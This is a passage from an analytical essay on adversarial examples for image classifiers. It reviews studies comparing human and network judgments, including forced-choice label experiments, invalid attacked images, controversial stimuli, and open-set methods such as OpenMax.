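Firestone still counts some failures as real deficits under the distinction, and his example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on problems of this kind, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million examples. Differences in eyesight can't explain the gap, and neither can the choice of labels, because people and networks had the same two.

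Even this example is now less certain. Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only, have a fundamental difficulty with visual relations. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback. A failure on one fair test may still disappear with a different network or more training.

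Firestone also recommends matching the test material to the system being tested. In one earlier study, people's accuracy dropped suddenly when a cropped patch of a photograph became slightly too small, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had used people to select the patches. When Funke and colleagues used a network to select them, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

### Near misses on a long list

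Firestone argues that if one person calls Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another calls it "marble", their vision need not differ much, especially if each would have given the other's answer second. Likewise, a classifier's wrong label for an altered picture might have been its second choice for the original. This is especially likely on ImageNet, where 130 of the 1,000 classes are dogs and their relatives.

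In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. They altered the photographs to fool one network, then gave them to the others, and found 289,244 cases where a second network chose a wrong label.

In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label had been among that network's top five for the original photograph. Since the correct label held first place, only four wrong labels could count, and a wrong label picked at random would be one of them just 0.4% of the time. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717, but that would be 74.6%. The 71.1% comes from the paper's table.)

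Many of the wrong labels were also close in meaning. The table shows how often the wrong label for an animal came from the same group. The last column is the share to expect if the wrong label were a random pick from the other 999 classes:

| Group | Classes | Mislabelled cases | Wrong label in same group | Random wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and relatives | 130 | 53,294 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
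| Birds | 59 | 22,402 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Arthropods | 47 | 13,200 | 67.1% | 4.6% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 7,635 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
| Primates | 20 | 9,333 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Cats | 13 | 3,895 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Aquatic vertebrates | 16 | 5,355 | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 6,206 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

The dog photographs were also easier to attack. Each one produced about 21 wrong labels across the attacks and networks, compared with about 14 for each of the other photographs. A boundary between two similar breeds is probably easier to cross than one between a dog and a teapot.

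These figures give a rough estimate of how many errors come from the fine labels. If each of the eight groups counted as a single class, about 87,000 of the 289,244 errors would disappear. That is a substantial share, 30%, but most of the errors would remain. Merging similar man-made objects would remove some more. Treating all 410 classes of living things as one would remove 46%, but the classifier then couldn't tell a dog from a spider.

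The top-five figure is harder to interpret. Ozbulak and colleagues say that the labels it counts are often very similar to the correct one, and the animal groups support this. But the figure counts any label that the network ranked in its top five for the original photograph, including any that a person would find unreasonable.

The attacks may also have made near misses more likely. One of the two methods could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, more than nine times the usual ImageNet limit. Changes that large could obscure the details that distinguish one breed from another. Ozbulak and colleagues also designed the changes to push one network towards a selected class, then counted any wrong label from a second network as an untargeted success. A change tuned to one network may act on another mainly as general damage to the picture, which would tend to produce near misses.

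Attackers who can choose the wrong label can pick one so unlike the true class that no sensible merging of classes would remove the error. For example, an attack can give an orange a surface texture that makes a network label it "power drill". Zhou and Firestone collected 106 such objects, rendered in three dimensions, each of which Inception v3 assigned to the attacker's chosen class with over 95% confidence from at least three viewpoints. Another attack made the network label a daisy "jaguar" and could work by changing only 2% of the pixels, near the edge of the picture.

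These images were selected because the attacks succeeded, so they show that distant errors are possible but not how common they are. Ozbulak and colleagues note that targeted attacks transfer to other networks far less often than untargeted ones. An attacker who wants a particular distant label will therefore usually need access to the network itself, or at least to its outputs.

Shorter lists of classes provide a more direct test. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and an ordinary network can still fall to 0% accuracy on it under attack. A few of the classes are fairly similar, such as cars and trucks, but that can't explain why the network gets every image wrong.

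Zimmerli and colleagues compared five networks with six people on photographs from ten visually distinct ImageNet classes. They overlaid geometric patterns on the photographs at three levels of opacity. The people labelled 25 photographs at each level, with no time limit, and the networks labelled the full set. Both groups could choose only from the ten classes.

Both people and networks classified the clean photographs nearly perfectly, and people averaged above 93% at every opacity level. An ordinary ResNet50's accuracy dropped sharply at the lowest opacity, while a transformer and a CLIP model held up there but fell steeply at higher ones. At the highest opacity, even the best networks missed about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

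A ResNet50 trained on similar patterns came close to human accuracy, although it had the same architecture and the same ten labels as the ordinary ResNet50. So neither the architecture nor the length of the label list can explain the failure. But the human sample was tiny, and Zimmerli and colleagues chose this pattern because it had been particularly effective against some of the networks. The patterns were also plainly visible, so the result is weak evidence about changes as small as the one made to the panda image.

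### When the scored answer is wrong

Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, but some photographs show more than one object from ImageNet's list of labels. If a network correctly names one of the other objects, its answer counts as an error. An attacker could therefore claim success merely by changing the network's answer from one true label to another.

In *SCOOTER*, a framework that uses human viewers to test attacks, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the original photograph has exactly one correct label and the network gives that label before the attack. For their experiments, they kept only photographs that an earlier relabelling of ImageNet had marked as showing a single ImageNet object. After further checks, 2,966 photographs remained.

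Ozbulak and colleagues required only that all seven networks agree with the official label. Some of their top-five errors may therefore have been correct names for a second object in the image, though nobody has counted how many. This objection applies best to untargeted attacks on cluttered scenes. It does not explain why the panda photograph was classified as a gibbon, since the photograph contains no gibbon.

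An attack can also change what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this on CIFAR-10 with the most robust network they had trained. The network labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those 2,629 attacked pictures and marked each answer as high or low confidence.

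The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 28% of the network's failures. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Some of these pictures clearly show an object of the wrong class, while the rest of the invalid pictures show no clear object.

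The effect on the scores was as follows:

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures raised the network's score by nearly six points, so the benchmark overstates this network's error rate. But the estimated human score rose by about as much, and the gap between the two scores stayed at 17 points. People could still label most of the pictures that the network got wrong.

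The estimate of human accuracy is generous because it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. If they got 94% of those right, which is about people's usual accuracy on CIFAR-10, the overall human score would be roughly 86% instead of 90.46%. The estimate also relies on only three people, all members of the research team. Some of the pictures were hard even before the attack. On average, people correctly labelled only around 85–89% of the originals, compared with about 64% of the 2,629 attacked pictures.

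Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar ceiling from a different direction. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For artificial data of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training pictures. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The researchers convert this remaining loss to an accuracy of about 90%.

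The formula's ceiling closely matches the human estimate, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as a sign that invalid pictures cause the ceiling. That is plausible, but the formula extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that human-level accuracy would require about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. All the networks were also of one type, WideResNet, so another architecture might level off at a different accuracy.

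The human accuracy figure is also limited because the attack searched for pictures that fool the network, and people only saw the results. Their accuracy would presumably be lower if an attacker could search for pictures that fool people.

A score of 100% is an unrealistic standard on this benchmark for both people and networks. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human ability.

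The 28% probably doesn't apply to ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that people are easier to fool with pictures made to attack a robust network. An attack on such a network often has to add features that people can see. An ordinary network fails on changes that people barely notice, so invalid pictures should explain far fewer of its errors. This objection to the test becomes stronger as networks improve, and it was much weaker for the early results that started the dispute.

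Attacks that can change a picture's pixels by any amount need more checking. Fazlija and colleagues tested six such attacks, which recolour a photograph or alter it with an image generator. They asked 346 people to rate real and altered pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed only if the average ratings for real and altered pictures differed by no more than 0.2.

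None of the six attacks came close, and the smallest difference was 1.1. The attack with that difference fooled a hardened ResNet-50 on only 8% of the pictures. The attack that fooled it on 92% had the lowest rating, −1.69. These results undermine the claim that such attacks are imperceptible.

The ratings don't show that the original labels are wrong, though, because people can notice that a lizard has turned red and still call it a lizard. This uncertainty about the labels matters most for an attack called ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with the main object in abstract form. Researchers should ask people what such a picture shows before counting a network's answer as an error.

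Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, did ask people this about pictures made from scratch. They start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and use a language model to add unusual details. An image generator draws the result, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. They then keep whichever picture gives ResNet-50 the highest loss, and can repeat the process to add more details. Accuracy fell by about 45% on these pictures, including for classifiers that played no part in the selection.

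One caption ended up describing the dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. A network that named the cup would be right about the picture, but the test would count its answer as an error. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore gave seven people four choices for each picture: the intended label, the network's label, both or neither. "Both" would mean that the network had named something in the picture, while "neither" would mean that the intended label no longer fit and the network's label didn't fit either.

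This is a much better check than asking whether a picture looks altered. However, Sivakumar and colleagues report only how people's answers compared with the detector's, not how many answers were "both" or "neither". People and the detector agreed on whether the true object was present in 521 of 699 pictures. The detector accepted 79 pictures in which people didn't see the object and rejected 99 in which they did.

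The paper reports a score of 84% for the detector, which it calls recall in one place and precision in another. Under either reading, 13–16% of the accepted pictures lacked the true object. If the same share applies to the final test set, it is too small to explain a 45% fall in accuracy. But the share could well be higher there, because the method keeps the pictures with the highest loss, and ResNet-50 will usually have a high loss on a picture without the true object. The missing "both" answers could account for more of the fall.

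### Systems that act on the label

These arguments are about whether a network has learned the wrong things, which is a separate question from whether an attacker can exploit it. They therefore matter less to someone who has to protect a working system. A door that opens whenever a classifier returns a certain label will open even if that label was only the best of a poor set of options. Zhou and Firestone accept this and describe adversarial images as a dangerous development, despite their doubts about what the images reveal.

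Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to the tests on security grounds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unconnected to any specific threat. They say that anyone who studies a game for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic attack that fits its rules. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had helped to popularise these toy games with his one-step attack.

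They distinguish five limits on what an attacker can submit. The table adds the panda and the dotted canvas to their examples:

| Limit | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given picture with changes that nobody can detect | The altered panda |
| Preserved content | A given picture with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
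| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | A convincing mask worn to impersonate someone |
| Required content | Anything that contains or does a certain thing | Malware that still has to work |
| No limit | Anything at all | The dotted canvas |

A test that allows only small changes to pixels may have little to do with a real attack. For example, someone might stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while an automated system looks for copies of the broadcast. The streamer needs the system to miss the match but doesn't need to hide the changes from viewers, who will accept a cropped picture or a large border. People already do this, sometimes by filming a television screen, and a defence that works only against invisible changes would not stop them.

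The attacker's goal also determines whether confusing two similar classes matters. A streamer who wants to keep a system from recognising a fight benefits from any wrong answer. Confusing one dog breed with another would rarely help anyone, and Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether it should count as much as misreading a road sign, as it does in robust accuracy.

Who moves first also matters. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train on them. Most research on small changes instead assumes that the defender releases a network and the attacker then searches for its weaknesses. Gilmer and colleagues blame unclear rules about this order for some of the repeated cycles in which researchers proposed a way to detect attacks and others soon broke it.

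Zhou and Firestone doubt that panda-style changes are much of a threat on the road, because slightly rotating or rescaling the image usually restores the correct label. They expect attacks on cars or baggage scanners to use visible patterns instead, like the textured orange that fools a network from several angles. A car maker that tested only small pixel changes could therefore get a good score and still miss the attacks most likely to work.

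## Whether people fail in the same way when given the same choice

Giving people the same forced choice is one way to test the defence of AlexNet's "bagel" label for the golden blob. If people also choose "bagel", the forced choice explains much of the apparent failure. If they prefer another label or scatter their answers across the list, the network must be using something in the picture that people don't.

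The comparison can't be exact because nobody can read 1,000 labels for every picture. Researchers shorten the list, and the results depend heavily on which labels they keep. Most of these experiments also record only which label people chose, so even perfect agreement wouldn't explain why a network was 99% confident.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone told people about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then showed them pictures that had fooled a network and asked them to guess the machine's answer. They ran eight experiments online, each with a new group of about 200 people (400 in the last).

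The table gives two measures. Average agreement is the share of answers that matched the network's label. Zhou and Firestone reported it only for the first experiment. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated it for all eight. The last column gives the share of people who matched the network more often than guessing would predict, which is the measure Zhou and Firestone emphasised.

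| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Guessing | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| The same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Evolved static | Eight pictures to match to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
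| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| Textured 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

In the first experiment, people preferred AlexNet's label to a random one for 45 of Nguyen and colleagues' 48 patterns. Colour alone might explain this, since someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for a golden blob may pick "bagel" merely because bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel". Agreement fell but stayed above 50%, and Zhou and Firestone conclude that people can notice deeper features that separate the network's first choice from close rivals.

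Dujmović and colleagues doubt that AlexNet's second choice was a close alternative to its first. AlexNet generally gave its first choice more than 99% confidence, so the second got less than 1% and might not be the label that people would find hardest to reject.

The two experiments with all 48 labels differed only in their instructions. One group guessed the machine's answer and the other labelled the pictures. Agreement was about 10% in both, so the result doesn't seem to depend on people imagining how a machine might go wrong.

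The last three experiments used perturbed images, and they are weaker evidence about forced choice than the high percentages suggest. In each, the correct label was available to the network but not to the people. One photograph showed a subway train that a network labelled "milk can" because of a noisy patch in the corner. People had to choose between "milk can" and a random wrong label. The creators of this attack had noted that the altered pixels sometimes look like a miniature version of the target object. People could apparently see the milk can, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have overlooked the train.

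The digit result is weaker still. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post reanalysing the same data, found that people answered "8" very often, whatever label the network had given. The post also criticises the static experiment because all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people could rule out those they had already used. Agreement did rise by about 1.6 percentage points per trial. But the fitted line starts at roughly 25%, twice the guessing rate, so elimination can't explain the whole result.

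### How the same answers gave both 90% and 10%

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it at least twice, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. By this rule, 88% of people agreed in one experiment and 90% in the other. But the average person matched the network on fewer than five of the 48 pictures, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on half or more.

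Dujmović and colleagues work out how blindfolded people would score. The chance of k matches is

$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

About 37% of blindfolded people would match once and 26% would match at least twice, so the rule would count 45% of them as agreeing. If everyone instead had a 10% chance of matching on each picture, the same formula would give a score of nearly 98%. The score therefore nearly reaches its maximum as real agreement rises from 2% to 10%, and it can hardly rise any further.

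Average agreement has its own problem, because it depends on the number of options. One correction assumes that a person either recognises the network's label or guesses evenly among all K options. If a is the average agreement, the share recognised is

$$q = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

This gives 48% for the first experiment and 8% for the same patterns with all 48 labels. If people had recognised the labels, the length of the list should have made little difference. The gap suggests that they had partial information, which was often enough to reject a random alternative but rarely enough to single out one label. For example, someone who could narrow the list to ten labels and then guessed among them would agree with the network 10% of the time.

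Firestone defended the original statistic in a signed peer review of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, which the journal eLife published. He argued that if someone claims a diet is totally ineffective, finding that 95% of dieters lost some weight is enough to refute the claim, even if most lost only a pound. Firestone said that he and Zhou had set out to refute Nguyen and colleagues' claim that their pictures were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He added that Nguyen later agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

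The analogy is sound, and the individual results support it. According to the blog post, 47.4% of the people who guessed the machine's answer from 48 labels scored significantly better than chance individually. That required at least four matches, which fewer than 2% of people choosing at random would reach. The agreement between people and the machine was therefore real and widespread, but small.

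Dujmović and colleagues reply that Zhou and Firestone also made larger claims, such as "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices", and that counting the people who agreed with the machine more often than chance can't support these. They also note that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that it is possible to produce unrecognisable pictures, not that every picture was unrecognisable. The average is the better statistic for judging how much of the network's behaviour the forced choice explains, because the size of the agreement matters.

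The 10% may be somewhat too low, however. Firestone notes that people often answered within a few seconds, which isn't long enough to read 48 labels. Dujmović and colleagues focused on the 48-label version because it comes closest to the network's task.

Agreement also varied between patterns. With 48 labels, it was at or below chance for 21 of the patterns, and people's most common answer differed from the network's for at least three-quarters of the patterns. On average, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth among people's answers, although it was in their top five for 63% of the patterns. A few patterns, such as the one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the object they are labelled as. The network's label is hardly a failure in these cases, so they should not count as evidence for either side.

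### When other labels also fit

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people would still agree with the network when given better alternatives. They gave people four labels to choose from for each of ten patterns. One pattern, which AlexNet labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. One group of 100 people chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have such a curve. A second group of 100 chose among the network's label and three random ones.

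With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With competing alternatives, they agreed 28.5% of the time. Corrected for guessing, agreement fell from 33% to 5%. The network had chosen among the same competing labels, along with all the others in ImageNet, and was still more than 99% confident in its choice.

Firestone objects that this is close to circular. The researchers see images much as other people do, so by choosing the alternatives they thought fit best, they more or less ensured that other people would choose them too. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't claim that agreement would be near chance with all 1,000 labels. The objection makes 28.5% a poor estimate of human agreement in general. But the competing labels were all on the network's list, so a person who read the full list would have seen them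 too. Random alternatives usually leave out these competing labels, and that probably inflated the 74% in Zhou and Firestone's first experiment.

Agreement also depended on which picture represented a class. Nguyen and colleagues' search produced five pictures for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the class. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the pictures chosen as most like their class, and another group agreed below chance on those chosen as least like it, though the network was equally confident about both sets. So the network hadn't learned to require the features people look for, even for a class like "penguin".

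The next experiment compared types of fooling image and gave people ten options for each picture, so guessing would match the network's label 10% of the time. For patterns and static made to fool ImageNet networks, people chose the network's label 26% of the time on average. For pictures made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits, they did so 13.5% of the time for patterns and 10.4% for static. Dujmović and colleagues attribute the slightly above-chance result for the digit patterns to a general preference for answering "0" or "1".

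They also made new static pictures by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. For each class, 200 people saw five real photographs and had to pick the matching picture from three of the static ones. The participants did no better than chance, and they didn't match any single picture significantly more often than chance. People had done better with Zhou and Firestone's evolved static, but those pictures often had a small object-like shape near the centre.

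This is the clearest case of a network being confident where people forced to choose can only guess. Even Firestone calls the experiment interpretable, though he would answer that human eyes are too weak to detect the relevant changes. That explanation is plausible for slight changes hidden in random pixels, but less so for Gupta and colleagues' canvases, where bright dots stand out on black.

The last experiment used pictures that fool many networks at once. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people tend to find such pictures similar to the target class. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.6%. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random labels, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels.

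The below-chance result is partly due to how the pictures and competing labels were chosen. One of the researchers had removed pictures that simply looked like their class, and the competing labels were based on what 20 other people had said they saw. Still, the networks agreed with one another far more often on these pictures than on the earlier ones. People agreed with the networks about as often as before, so they mostly didn't share whatever the networks had in common.

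### Small biases towards the network's answer

Fooling images have no correct label, so disagreement about them may seem unimportant. For perturbed images, the closest equivalent test is whether a change that makes networks misclassify an image also pushes people towards the same wrong label.

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second each, then covered each photograph with random patterns. People chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". With so little time, they made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence could show up as additional mistakes. The attack changed brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, and targeted ten networks at once.

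As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of noise the same but broke its alignment with the picture. The table shows how many people were less accurate on the altered photographs:

| Labels | People tested | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than with the flipped change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
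| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another condition, neither label was correct. People might see an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target more than half the time in all three groups, which simple damage to the picture can't explain.

The effect was much smaller in people than in networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, since the group sizes match. In it, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. Two networks that the attack had not targeted gave the attacker's label 57–89% of the time, depending on the pictures. With unlimited time, people usually named the altered photographs correctly.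 Their error rate on cats and dogs was 13.5%, against 8.9% with the flipped control, and part of that gap may have arisen because the changes covered useful details.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 brightness levels. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category. For example, they might see two copies of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose the one that looked more like a cat. Since both copies show the same omelette, its appearance can't favour either one.

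In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people chose the network's answer slightly more than half the time (roughly 53% to 57%). When the researchers changed the question about the omelettes from "cat" to "truck", people's choices shifted accordingly, which rules out a mere preference for the sharper or less distorted copy.

With changes of two brightness levels, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes made it 85.3% of the time. If all other choices were random, with even odds, the changes determined 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

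The 52% is reliable because it comes from thousands of choices. It shows that the changes that mislead networks also have some effect on people's choices, as one would expect if some of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features slightly influence human vision. This counts against the view that people and networks see entirely different things.

The experiment doesn't show that people fail in the same way as networks. It was designed so that the main content of the photograph could not guide the choice, and a forced choice turns even a very faint impression into an answer. In ordinary labelling, people can and do use the main content. They made relatively few errors when they labelled single photographs with changes of 16 levels. The network fails because the faint signal overrides the main content, and people and networks still differ greatly in this respect.

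Some small changes do affect people strongly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) designed changes using networks hardened by adversarial training, mostly ResNet50, and limited the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures. These changes could reliably make people see a different category, while changes designed with ordinary networks did not. So human vision has nearby category boundaries too, and hardened networks are better than ordinary ones at finding them. But if most people now see a different object, the picture's correct label may have changed, as in many of the attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues checked.

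### Pictures on which two networks disagree

A different test doesn't need a correct label. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, proposed searching for pictures that two networks label differently and then asking people what they see. People can't agree with both networks, so at least one network must differ from human judgment.

On small pictures and handwritten digits, this method favoured hardened networks over ordinary ones. When both networks were hardened, however, the search often produced pictures that people could not recognise. Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator to keep the pictures object-like. They tested the four hardened ImageNet networks described earlier and made each picture as follows:

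1. Choose two networks and assign each a different class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Feed 130 numbers to BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Two of them set the mixture of the two classes and the rest vary the details.
3. Search for numbers that make each network confident in its own class. The search tries 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds and needs only the networks' outputs.
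4. Repeat from different starting points and keep the three pictures with the strongest disagreement.

If p₁ is the first network's confidence in class A and p₂ is the second network's confidence in class B, the search minimises

$$L = -\log p_1(A) - \log p_2(B)$$

This is near zero only when both networks are almost certain of their conflicting answers. There were 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered pairs of classes drawn from eight.

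Sixty people labelled 168 pictures each, so every picture got ten answers. They had no time limit, chose between the same two classes as the networks, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. For each network, the researchers took whichever of the two classes had the higher logit and ignored the other 998 labels.

On pictures that targeted them, the four networks agreed with people as follows:

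| Network | Agreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% |

The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, so people were not guessing at random. The four figures in the table average 50.0%, but the design guarantees that average, so it is not evidence that hardened networks are no better than a coin toss at predicting what people see. On every picture, one network chooses A and the other chooses B, so a person's choice always matches exactly one of them, and the two networks' agreement rates must add up to 100%.

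Reznik and colleagues write that the way the pictures were made did not force the near-chance results. That is true of any one network, but the average across networks had to be near chance. A network whose category boundaries matched people's could have won nearly all its contests, leaving the others below 50%. The researchers checked this by simulating human answers from each network's predictions in turn, with enough variation added to match the real disagreement between people. The network used to generate the answers scored 85.5–87.9%.

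The informative finding is therefore that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, even though two are convolutional and two are transformers, and their robust accuracy ranges from 42.2% to 62.3%. In head-to-head comparisons, the share of human answers that matched a given network ranged from 42.1% to 57.9%, and no share differed significantly from an even split.

Reznik and colleagues stress that agreement stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people gave the same answer, and for answers that people called certain. The same arithmetic forces the average to be 50% for these parts of the data too. But the design doesn't force the narrow range, which was 45.3–54.5% for the unanimous pictures and 48.0–52.6% for the certain answers. A network that matched people well should have stood out most on these pictures.

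A measure that includes confidence has no such fixed average, because a network can be more confident in its class when people agree with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly but significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

The 50% constraint also doesn't apply to networks that weren't used to make a picture. Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6–72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other three. The researchers also tested 17 more hardened networks from the RobustBench ranking on all 1,008 pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 points (confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0).

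This result is the study's best evidence that the networks categorise images differently from people. The label list can't explain the difference, because the people and the networks had the same two options. The result also suggests that resisting small changes to an image and categorising images as people do are separate abilities. Among the 17 networks, neither accuracy under attack nor size was significantly related to agreement with people.

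These pictures are artificial blends, often with no objectively correct label, and the search chose them because hardened networks disagreed about them. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often networks make mistakes on ordinary photographs. The 17 additional networks differed in training methods and data, but their developers hardened them all against the same kind of small change as the four targeted ones, so some may have shared the weaknesses that the search found. Nobody searched for pictures that divide people in the same way. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have comparable blind spots, but finding them would require thousands of answers from the same person for each picture.

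## Whether the failures disappear when the classifier may decline

Letting a classifier answer "none of these" prevents some failures, but fewer than we would expect if forced choice caused them. Much of the benefit can also disappear once an attacker takes the option into account.

### Ways to decline

The simplest method is a confidence threshold: the classifier declines whenever its top label scores below, say, 90%. This needs no new training and works fairly well on unfamiliar pictures that nobody has optimised to raise the classifier's confidence. It is nearly useless against a search that maximises confidence, because an image that scores 99.61% will pass any threshold that most real photographs pass. Averaging the confidence of several networks makes the search harder but does not stop it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns to maximise the average confidence of three ImageNet networks,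 and after 4,000 generations the patterns reached 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

Another method adds a class and trains the network to use it for pictures that belong to none of the other classes. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) also describes training losses that use such pictures without adding a class. These losses push the network to spread its confidence for them evenly over the existing labels. Both approaches depend on which pictures the trainer supplies, and nobody can supply an example of everything the network might be given.

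A distance check looks inside the network instead. Its designer runs the training pictures through the network, records the values in a late layer, and averages them for each class. The check then rejects a new picture whose values lie far from every average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. With h for the new picture's values and μ_k for the average of class k, it is

$$d_k = \sqrt{(h - \mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)}$$

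The matrix Σ records how much each value normally varies and how the values vary together. If one value usually varies by 10 and another by 0.1, a gap of 1 is ordinary for the first and extreme for the second.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, built a distance check into the final layer. They blame fooling images partly on the fixed label set and call softmax a significant part of the problem. Their replacement, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class without training on any unknown pictures:

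1. For each class, average the logits of the training pictures that the network labelled correctly. A hammerhead shark typically produces high logits for other sharks and whales too, but not for "baseball".
2. Measure how far those pictures lie from their average, and fit a curve to the largest distances. The curve gives the probability that a new picture is an outlier for the class.
3. For a new picture, lower the logits of the top few classes according to these probabilities, and add the amount removed to the logit for "unknown".
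4. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Decline if "unknown" wins or if the winner's confidence is too low.

Suppose three classes have logits of 10, 4 and 2, and softmax gives the first a probability of 99.7%. If the picture has a 70% chance of being an outlier for that class and fits the others normally, the first logit falls to 3 and the other 7 goes to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" 93% and the first class 1.7%.

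OpenMax relies on the idea that a search for a fooling image raises one logit without giving the related classes their usual values. To get past OpenMax, the search would also have to keep the other 999 logits in a normal pattern. That is harder, but a search could aim for it directly, and Bendale and Boult could only hope that any image meeting all these conditions would also look right to people.

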